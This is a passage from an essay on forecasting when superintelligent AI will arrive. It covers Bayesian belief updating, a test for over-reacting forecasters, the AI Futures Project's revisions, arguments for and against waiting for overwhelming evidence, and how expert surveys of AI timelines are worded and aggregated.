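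How far the median shifts depends on the forecast's tail. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts for when the Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance of arriving by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave it 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. If each man's median date passed with no Automated Coder and no other news, each would have to lower his probability of arrival by the later date from 90% to 80%. Kokotajlo's new median would still fall before April 2030, but Lifland's could be decades away.

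### Testing for too much movement

A credence that keeps rising and falling is suspicious even when each step looks reasonable. Someone with consistent beliefs whose credence is 20% can assign at most a two-thirds chance to it ever reaching 30%, and once it is at 30%, at most a seven-eighths chance to it falling back to 20%. The chance of ten such round trips is less than half a percent.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a general test that doesn't require any opinion about how strong the evidence was. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in credence. They measure uncertainty at credence p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when the person is certain. For a consistent person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

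The proof needs only conservation of expected evidence. When a credence goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average of q is p, so the average of the right-hand side is zero.

Suppose someone's credence in a SAR before 2029 goes from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.6. The movement is 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.25, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. A person who starts at 0.5 should expect a total movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known. This person has already moved that much and is still almost as unsure as at the beginning.

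That suggests overreaction, but a consistent person could easily follow the same path. Suppose the first piece of evidence was equally likely to move their probability to 0.2 or 0.8, and the second had a one-third chance of moving it from 0.2 to 0.6 and a two-thirds chance of moving it to zero. Both steps satisfy the rule, and this path has a one-in-six chance of occurring. The equality holds on average over all the paths the evidence might have produced, and we have seen only one of them.

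A single path of beliefs can be improbable enough to count as strong evidence of bad updating. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, for a question that starts at 0.5 and is eventually settled, a consistent person has at most a 5% chance of moving by more than about 2.07 in total. They believe, based on numerical work, that the true cutoff is closer to 1.31. The person in the example would have to swing between 0.2 and 0.6 about eight times to exceed even the lower cutoff.

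The test is more informative when applied to many paths together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' movement was 20% greater than their fall in uncertainty. Those who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others, so moving a lot seems to be a personal habit. Overreacting to news and forgetting how improbable something was to begin with both cause excess movement.

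The test misses some errors. It can't detect an error in a change that starts from exactly 0.5, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Someone who ignores all the news also passes, because their beliefs show no movement and no fall in uncertainty. The test also can't be applied to a list of dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that when people report only the expected value of some quantity, any sequence of values could come from a consistent person. Dates lack the limits of 0 and 1 that give changes in a credence a known scale.

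### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed, mostly as median dates. The table shows medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 come from the project's history of its forecasts, and the last row comes from Kokotajlo and colleagues.

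| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with the *AI 2027* scenario | 2028 | 2031 | First versions of the group's model |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Ryan Greenblatt's arguments (Kokotajlo); corrections to the model, and a study in which AI slowed programmers down (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
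| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |

In August 2026, both men again moved their dates for the Automated Coder about half a year earlier, before the much larger revision in November.

The largest shift toward later dates came in December 2025, when the AI Futures Project published a model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and the group broke down this five-year difference by cause.

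| Change | Approximate delay | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year | Partly evidence: 0.6 years came from horizons growing more slowly than expected |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years | Modelling |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | Revised projection |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on progress | 1 year | Modelling |

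At least three of the five years came from better modelling, and only 0.6 clearly came from new measurements. The April model's makers hadn't noticed that it assumed improvements in AI software don't get harder to find. The model also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way.

Forecasters should expect news about the world to leave their credence unchanged on average. Correcting a bug is different, because it shows that the earlier credence never followed from the forecaster's own assumptions. The limits on doubling and total movement can't be used to work out how often such corrections should happen. But forecasters can still allow for mistakes they haven't found, and they should make that allowance larger if their corrections keep moving their credence in the same direction.

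Lifland did allow for unknown errors. In April 2025 his median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030, later than the December 2028 date from one version of the model. When the new model appeared, he moved his own date to mid-2032, a much smaller change than the model's. He added a delay for unknown errors again in December and in August 2026. The August delay was smaller than in 2025 because the group had tested the new model better.

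The April 2026 revision came mostly from evidence. New AI models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, but that change was a judgment about the milestone, not a measurement.

In August, Lifland and colleagues mainly changed their method, adding forecasts based on engineers' speed-up and on revenue. They also settled what they were forecasting. Until then, some of them had assumed that nobody would slow AI down, and others hadn't thought much about it. From August, all their dates assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. That would bring the date forward for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown, even if their beliefs about AI hadn't changed.

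A remark Kokotajlo made in December 2025 seems to break the conservation rule. He wrote that private information pushed him towards "somewhat shorter timelines in expectation", and that he planned to revisit the question within about three months and expected to update in that direction. Yet he kept his median where the model put it. If he expected his credence in an early arrival to be higher on average, he should have raised it immediately. In April, he did move his forecast to an earlier date. But he had listed the private information among several considerations before settling on the December number, so he may already have weighed part of it against his reasons for caution. He could also have consistently expected a probable small move towards earlier dates if he saw a small chance of a large move towards later ones, but "in expectation" suggests that he meant the average.

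We can't tell from the published medians whether the group moved too much overall. Augenblick and Rabin's test requires each forecaster's credence in one fixed event. Suppose Kokotajlo's credence in TED-AI by the end of 2028 was 50% in April 2025, 30% in January 2026 and 40% in April 2026. These figures are invented, but they fit the direction of his medians. The movement is 0.05 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.01. That is slightly more movement than the ideal, but the excess is far too small to show that he overreacted.

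### The charge of postponement

Critics read this record as showing that the predicted date keeps receding. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported in October that Kokotajlo had revised his median in January from 2027 to 2034. The AI Futures Project's record instead shows his median moving from 2028 to December 2030. By the time the article appeared, he had also moved his dates earlier twice.

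The group had answered the same charge in January, when several newspapers made it. Its main reply was that the newspapers had started from 2027, the mode (the single most likely year), although the authors' medians were already later at publication. The newspapers had also taken the date on the model's website to be Kokotajlo's, but the site was using Lifland's settings. In comments on a forum copy of the reply, the authors said they had written to each publication. Only one answered, and it denied that its article contained any error.

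The group already held the later medians when it published the scenario. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But the group admits that it didn't report its medians very prominently, and readers were likely to remember the year in the scenario's title.

The reply also answers only part of the charge. Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025, and a year later it was December 2030. His median had moved more than three years later in twelve months, through several revisions in the same direction. The passing of time explains little of this. If he had given TED-AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, its failure to arrive would have moved his median by a few months at most. Most of the change must have come from slower progress than he expected and from faults in the April model.

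Comparing events with the scenario itself helps show how much was slow progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. They were grading their own forecasts, and the result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February. Still, a pace of 65% to 75% fits a delay of a year or two, not the seven years in Voss's headline.

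Over a longer period the dates have mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by the end of that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031 in April 2025. Time passing without arrival can only push a median later, so each of Lifland's five moves needed news or arguments strong enough to outweigh that effect. Five in a row suggest that his first median was too late or that he reacted too slowly. One reason he gave is that in 2021 he was discounting early dates because he thought people who work on AI were biased towards them.

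## The argument for waiting until the evidence is unavoidable

In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he distrusted the people who gave them. A stricter person would keep expecting an ordinary future, in which 2035 is much like today with better software, until the evidence left no reasonable alternative.

There is a good case for waiting. People have predicted the end or transformation of the world many times, and ordinary expectations have outlasted all of those predictions. Some of the people now making such predictions work for companies that profit when others believe them. Most of us can't check the technical arguments, and a clever person can make a false argument sound right. Changing one's mind and plans takes effort and money. If superintelligence is close, the evidence will eventually become overwhelming, so a patient person will reach the truth anyway and avoid every false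 alarm before then.

That last step assumes that being late costs little, which depends on what the person is waiting to do. The argument covers four different policies:

- Keep your credence where it is until the evidence is overwhelming.
- Let your credence move, but say nothing alarming in public until the case is very strong.
- Let your credence move and say so, but take no costly action until you are nearly certain.
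- Update on measurements, but ignore long chains of reasoning that you can't check.

A person can adopt any one of these without the others. A juror who is 80% sure that a defendant is guilty should vote to acquit, because criminal courts require more certainty, but has no reason to pretend to be only 10% sure.

### Keeping the beliefs one already has

Leaving one's credence alone resembles what philosophers call epistemic conservatism. McGrath describes an epistemic conservative as someone who thinks that holding a belief gives it some positive standing, at least until something counts against it. Gilbert Harman defended a version in 1986. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* quotes his principle that a person may go on fully accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to".

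Harman's main reason was that people forget their evidence. Most people who believe that India has a larger population than the United States couldn't say where they learned it. If they had to drop every belief whose reasons they had forgotten, they would lose much of what they know.

David Christensen objected that if a coin lands out of sight and someone decides to believe it came up tails, the belief is unreasonable even though they have no special reason to think otherwise. He thinks the belief about India is reasonable because of other things the person knows, such as that they probably heard it from a reliable source and that nobody has contradicted them. Hamid Vahid replied that the coin is a poor comparison because the person who believes it came up tails never had any evidence to forget.

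The belief that 2035 will be much like today is closer to the belief about India. Most decades have resembled the one before, which is evidence for it. But a forecaster can include that evidence in the prior and then weigh new results against it.

Harman's principle also requires much less than "unavoidable" evidence. It allows a person to keep a belief until there is a special reason to drop it, and a result that is three times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it isn't may be such a reason. Harman was writing about full acceptance, not degrees of belief. Someone can move from 10% to 25% without dropping the belief that superintelligence probably won't arrive by the date in question.

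The principle applies to unusual beliefs as much as to ordinary ones. Someone who became convinced in 2024 that superintelligence would arrive in 2027 could use the principle to ignore every disappointing result since.

Lawrence Sklar defended a stronger claim, that we may keep a hypothesis even after learning that a rival explains the evidence equally well. Suppose someone who thinks AI will always need close supervision learns that the past ten years of progress fit just as well with AI soon doing research alone. Sklar would let them keep their view. But someone who had thought of the hypotheses in the opposite order could keep the opposite view on the same evidence. Another objection, according to the encyclopedia's article, is that each new rival that fits the facts should make a person less sure of the original hypothesis.

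Conservatism saves effort, but that is no reason to think the old belief is true. People can save most of that effort without ignoring any evidence. Someone who is tired of reconsidering superintelligence after every new model can do it every three months instead. Likelihood ratios multiply, so one update on five results gives the same credence as five separate updates. The person loses only the chance to act on the evidence sooner.

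### Starting from common sense

Bayes' rule describes how to change a credence but doesn't supply the first one. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought the starting credence should come from common sense, according to Econlib (2005).

Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) gives similar but more practical advice. He recommends believing what a broad group of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would judge trustworthiness by signs that most people would accept, such as success in business or science, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top 10% of people with an Ivy League-standard education.

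In one of Beckstead's examples, the world's smartest creationist debates an ordinary high school student who accepts evolution. The student would lose badly but should hardly update, because other people could have beaten the creationist just as easily. Someone who loses an argument about superintelligence to a well-prepared enthusiast can reason the same way.

This is advice about whose judgment to use, not advice to wait. Beckstead asks what trustworthy people would think if they had your evidence, which may differ from what they think now. He suggests finding out by trying to persuade them. If a judge and an engineer with no stake in AI study METR's time horizons and raise their estimate from 10% to 25%, that is evidence that common sense supports 25%.

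Beckstead also expects people to try less hard to be accurate when the rewards and risks are a long way off, as they seemed to be with AI for decades. He thinks his advice is weakest when people won't consider the arguments carefully, or when ignoring common opinion could bring large benefits, would have little downside and would soon be tested. But even where common opinion is unreliable, a person needs some reason to think their own judgment is better.

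### Arguments that sound right

Scott Alexander makes the best case for distrusting arguments in Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and thought it was obviously correct. He then thought the same of the rebuttals, and of the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, and their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be false.

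Alexander concluded that finding an argument about ancient history convincing gave him no evidence that it was true. If a false argument is as likely to convince him as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1 and he should keep his prior. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say, and if someone presents a brilliant case against them, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

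Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning on most other subjects. He also thinks only people who never learn this defence can discover that a basic belief is wrong. He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he didn't apply the policy to AI.

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, applied a similar argument to superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb. He began with the physicists who checked in 1945 that an atomic bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He then laid out six premises behind Bostrom's book on superintelligence, from the existence of thinking minds to the claim that an AI would want to improve itself.

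Cegłowski's best-known example appears in (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains*. Visitors in robes come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, you can't find a flaw in their argument. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything in your experience suggests that they belong to a cult. He advises trusting that experience over the argument. He calls this the outside view, but he uses the term more loosely than forecasters do and includes how the believers look and behave.

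The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, answered him in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. MIRI agreed that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person, but argued that it matters much less once you have examined what they say. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and someone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. In MIRI's view, a useful argument is more likely to hold up if its conclusion is true than if it is false.

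That is also Alexander's test. The two sides disagree about whether a listener can tell a good argument from a bad one, which depends on the listener and the subject. An engineer may be able to find the flaw in a bad argument about chips. Most people can't judge an argument about what a mind far more intelligent than ours would want. A person could reasonably use a likelihood ratio of 3 for a measured time horizon and 1 for a long argument about self-improving minds.

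Failed predictions matter most when choosing the prior, and a long record of them is a reason to start with a low one. Suppose 200 groups have predicted that the world would soon be transformed, and all of them were wrong. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next group a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about 0.5%. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 100 would still raise that to 33%.

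The comparison may also be poor, because most of those groups relied on revelation or on one person's authority, while forecasters of superintelligence publish measurements that others can check. Some of these forecasters' predictions have still failed, such as Moravec's expectation of human-level AI by 2010.

MIRI's other objection was that the outside view would reject every correct but unusual claim. It would have rejected a prediction by the agronomist Norman Borlaug that he would save a billion lives, because hardly anyone in history could have correctly predicted the same of themselves. But someone who rejected all such predictions would nearly always be right, so missing Borlaug doesn't show that the rule is a bad guide to belief. MIRI's case is stronger when it considers the consequences of mistakes. We can safely dismiss every first success until someone demonstrates it if failed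 experiments do little harm, but not if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

Cegłowski's complaint that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" has lost most of its force since 2016. MIRI had agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. But by June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the complaint, METR had been measuring time horizons for more than a year. Researchers still can't experiment on superintelligence, but they can test whether AI is gaining the abilities that would lead to it.

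### Five results in a row

Suppose two people each think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence will arrive by a certain date. Over the next two and a half years they see five results, six months apart, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 after allowing for the earlier ones. The first person updates after each result, going from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and finally 96%. The second stays at 10% until the evidence justifies more than 95%.

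In this example, superintelligence arrives in month 36, and useful preparation, such as setting up an agency to inspect AI companies, takes 18 months.

| Month | Credence of someone who updates | Credence of someone who waits for 95% | When preparation begun now would finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | month 18 |
| 6 | 25% | 10% | month 24 |
| 12 | 50% | 10% | month 30 |
| 18 | 75% | 10% | month 36 |
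| 24 | 90% | 10% | month 42 |
| 30 | 96% | 96% | month 48 |

The person who waits reaches the correct belief in month 30, six months before superintelligence arrives. If they start an agency then, it won't be ready until a year after superintelligence arrives. Someone who starts when they are 50% confident will have an agency running six months before superintelligence arrives.

The person who waits can lose even if there is nothing to prepare. In month 24 they still give superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the date, so they would think $10 a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays $100 if it does. Given the four results they have seen, the chance is 90% and the ticket is worth $90, so they lose $80 on average by selling it. An employer deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease, or a student choosing a profession, can make the same kind of mistake with more at stake.

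Waiting can work better when someone reports only the results that help persuade others. Suppose a company's model has a 60% chance of passing a hard test if superintelligence is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. A pass on a single planned test has a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the company runs ten such tests and announces just one pass, the chance that it has at least one to announce is nearly 100% if superintelligence is near and 89% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to about 1.12.

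Five announcements of that kind should raise a credence from 10% only to about 16%. Someone who triples the odds after each one reaches 96%, while someone who waits stays at 10%, which is much closer to 16%. Someone who asked how many tests the company ran would do better than both. If nobody will say and the listener can't estimate the number, leaving the credence unchanged is a reasonable approximation.

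Noisy results are also a reason for caution about changing plans. If each result raises or lowers the odds of superintelligence by a factor of 3, a credence could go from 10% to 25, 50, 25, 50 and 25%. An organisation that starts a project whenever its credence reaches 50% and cancels it at anything lower would start twice and cancel twice. It could avoid most of that waste by cancelling only below 15%, while still updating its credence after every result.

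### Waiting for METR

Some people did wait in 2026, paying little attention when AI companies said AI was speeding up their research, and then changing their forecasts sharply after METR's November report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" and complained that they were only making up for earlier failures to update.

His question relies on conservation of expected evidence. Anyone who was almost sure that METR would confirm a large speed-up should already have believed in one. But someone who distrusted the companies had good reason to be unsure what METR would find.

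Someone might think there is a 20% chance of a large speed-up at Anthropic. The company then says there is one. They think Anthropic would be 90% likely to say this if it were true and 60% likely if it weren't, since fast progress attracts investors. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so their credence rises to 27%.

METR then reports the same thing. Allowing for Anthropic having supplied the data, this person gives METR a 0.6 chance of confirming a real speed-up and a 0.1 chance of confirming a false one. The ratio is 6, so their credence rises to 69%. Before the report, they gave METR only a 24% chance of confirming the claim, so they were right to be surprised and to raise their credence a lot.

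Mowshowitz trusted the companies more. Someone who starts at the same 20% but thinks there is only a 0.05 chance that Anthropic would make the claim if it were false reaches 82% from the company's statement alone, and METR's report can add little. Both people are reasoning consistently but disagree about how often a company with a stake in the claim exaggerates, which the record of its past claims could help to settle.

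Alexander praises doctors for a similar habit. They ignore exciting new studies until reviewing institutes have checked them, because so many medical studies are wrong. In AI too, independent confirmation is new evidence, and it is sometimes much better evidence than the original claim. But a doctor who waits for the reviewers can still give a new drug a 30% chance of working, and someone who waited for METR should have updated their beliefs at least a little beforehand.

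### What free evidence is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers the decision's expected value. The proof compares two ways of choosing. Let EU(a | e) be the expected value of action a after seeing evidence e. Someone who chooses now has to pick one action for every possible result, and the best they can do is

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ]

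Someone who looks first can pick a different action for each result:

Σ P(e) × [ max over a of EU(a | e) ]

The second sum can't be smaller, because the best action for each result is at least as good, given that result, as any action chosen in advance. The second sum is larger whenever some possible result would make a different action better than the one chosen in advance.

In the test of a month-long research project, the forecaster starts by giving a SAR before 2029 a 30% chance. Success, which has a 32% chance, would raise this to 56%, and failure would lower it to 18%. Suppose preparing costs $2 million and saves $10 million if the SAR arrives. Preparing now has an expected gain of $1 million (30% of $10 million, minus the cost). Waiting for the result and preparing only after a success has an expected gain of 32% of about $3.6 million, or about $1.16 million. The free test is therefore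 worth about $160,000.

Someone who looks at the result but ignores it when setting their credence gets none of that value, so the theorem counts against refusing to update. It gives some support to delaying action, since deciding after the test is better than deciding before it.

But the theorem assumes that the evidence is free, and waiting for it often has a cost. If the delay reduces what preparation would save to $7 million, looking first has an expected gain of about $620,000, less than the $1 million from preparing immediately. The theorem also assumes that the person will update by Bayes' rule, will still have the same options afterwards, and won't change what happens by looking. The last assumption might fail if, for example, companies hurry because they know a government is studying whether to restrict AI.

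### Smoke without an alarm

Waiting has a further problem if the evidence never becomes unavoidable. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that it won't. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. When two of the three people were actors pretending not to care, the real student responded only 10% of the time.

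Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so each one acts calm while watching the others act calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but he thinks it helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

For AI, he thinks the smoke is "always going to be arguable". When a machine does something impressive, people learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than they thought. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the main lesson was that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. This reasoning can be sound in each case, but a person waiting for an undeniable sign may dismiss every sign that appears.

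Experts may not see superintelligent AI coming either. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. These cases show that a technology can seem remote even to the people about to build it, but not how often experts make this mistake, because Yudkowsky chose them to support his argument.

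He also described a conference panel at which famous AI researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said AI would not score 80% or 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, on which the best systems then scored 50% to 60%. A few months later there was a breakthrough on the test, though it fell short of 80%. Anyone waiting for unavoidable evidence about superintelligence can similarly ask themselves in advance what result would count, because if they can't say, they may never accept any result.

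Events since then have partly supported Yudkowsky. AI can now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, yet informed people still disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive. But he also expected heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing the worry until the very end, whereas Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027 and asked Congress to consider a delay.

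Katja Grace (2021) replied that people rarely need an alarm of this kind. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed put even though a fire alarm was ringing. Grace thinks concern usually grows in steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another gets up to look, and each step makes the next one less embarrassing. People came to worry about genetic engineering and the ozone layer in this way, with no single moment that convinced everyone.

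Evidence that doesn't depend on personal judgment helps because someone who would feel foolish saying "AI scares me" can cite a published test result instead. Grace advises following the signs as they appear, allowing for people's tendency to play down their fear, and not rushing to act merely because no alarm will ever sound.

A reader of the LessWrong essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that if most dangers lack an alarm, that is itself a serious problem. Whether gradual concern is enough depends on how fast the danger grows. The US National Academy of Sciences backed the theory of ozone depletion in 1976, and in 1987 countries signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. AI time horizons now grow tenfold in a year, so a response that takes eleven years could easily come too late.

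The smoke experiment also suggests a danger in waiting to speak. Suppose three officials each privately give superintelligence by 2030 a 50% chance, but none will say so until the case is overwhelming. Each sees two calm colleagues and takes their silence as evidence that superintelligence by 2030 is less likely. All three may end up at 30% without learning anything about AI. They could avoid this by stating their probabilities and how unsure they are, which is less alarming than a flat prediction and doesn't mislead anyone.

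### A high bar for action

Governments must choose between acting on limited evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait, a sudden advance could leave society unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

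Bengio and colleagues describe two approaches that may reduce the dilemma. One is an early-warning system that triggers specific safety measures when new evidence of a risk appears. The other is a rule that requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so that a lack of evidence no longer automatically favours release.

Neither approach requires anyone to keep their beliefs fixed. A government can update on every result and set a different bar for each measure, depending on what the measure costs and how easily it can be reversed. The bars in this table are invented, and the months come from the example with five results.

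| Measure | Credence required | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report how much AI speeds up their research | 25% | month 6 |
| Set up an inspection agency | 50% | month 12 |
| Halt the training of more capable models | 95% | month 30 |

This government is as reluctant to halt training as the person who waited for 95%, and would halt it in the same month. But by then it would have an inspection agency ready and two years of company reports, which would give it better evidence for deciding whether a halt is justified. A government that kept its credence at 10% until month 30 would have neither the agency nor the reports.

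The bars still have to leave enough time to act. In 2020 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching, such as fully self-driving cars. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that the canaries may leave too little time before human-level AI arrives. We can check a bar by counting backwards from when the response is needed. In the example, an agency that takes 18 months to build must be started by month 18, when the evidence supports a credence of 75%, so any bar above 75% would be too high, even if it looked reasonable on other grounds.

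A government can't know the arrival date, so it has to allow for a range of dates. It can also shorten the preparation by drafting the law and choosing the agency's staff before the evidence reaches the bar for acting. Yudkowsky suggests something similar for individuals who plan to work on AI safety later. He says they should spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can devise now, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. While raising money for MIRI, he had noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often postponed again when that year came.

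## What experts forecast and why they disagree

People who can't evaluate every new result themselves can start from what specialists expect. But specialists' dates for human-level AI range from next year to the next century. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and some comes from how the question was worded and how the answers were combined.

### What AI researchers said

The survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues is still one of the most quoted. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes how AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, recruited them. The project looked up people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and wrote to every address it could find, about 18,500 of which worked. It offered $50 for taking part, and 15% of the people it reached answered.

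The surveyed experts gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

Only 282 people answered a question about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. They had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty. Someone who expected HLMI in 2047 and gave those answers would think superintelligence 10% likely by 2049 and 60% likely by 2077.

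Another 299 people judged the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technology advance more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, and 47% thought the likelihood was 40% or less.

These answers date from October 2023, before any model had a time horizon of even an hour. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. As the title indicates, expectations had moved earlier again. But those researchers still answered three months before METR published its first time horizons.

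### Every task, or every occupation

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 774 people when machines would be able to do every occupation, which it calls full automation of labour. Their combined date was 2116, 69 years later than the 2047 date from those asked about every task (HLMI). But full automation of labour shouldn't come later than HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

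AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views, and nearly all of the gap must come from the questions. Perhaps "every task" is so abstract that people think of tasks AI almost does already, while "occupation" makes them picture a surgeon's or a judge's whole working week. The survey told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that can hardly account for a 69-year gap.

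Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as ability, which would justify a later date. But the question was whether machines "could be built" to do the work, not whether anyone would use them. Some respondents may have misread it the same way.

Most people have heard only the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that reports of the survey mention the HLMI result far more often than the one for occupations. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts had already described its own headline date as biased because it left out the question about occupations.

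The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance within a fixed number of years. The table shows their median answers.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within a fixed number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
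| Every occupation | 70 | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2043 when asked in one format and by 2063 when asked in the other. Most had probably never put a number on the question before, so the format could easily influence their answers.

The change between surveys is more informative than either date. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used nearly identical questions, so the effects of wording should mostly cancel out when they are compared. The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. However, AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023, which could account for some of the change.

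### Turning many answers into one year

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. AI Impacts fitted a gamma curve to each person's points, then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each year.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through three points. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. When Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points, individual forecasts changed a good deal, but the combined result hardly moved.

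The averaging has a larger effect. Averaging the years themselves would be useless, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labour was about 784,000 years, compared with a median of 70. Averaging probabilities avoids that problem but has an effect of its own, as an example with three hypothetical researchers shows.

| Chance of HLMI | First | Second | Third | Mean | Median |
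|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by 2040 | 2% | 5% | 80% | 29% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 20% | 95% | 99% | 71% | 95% |

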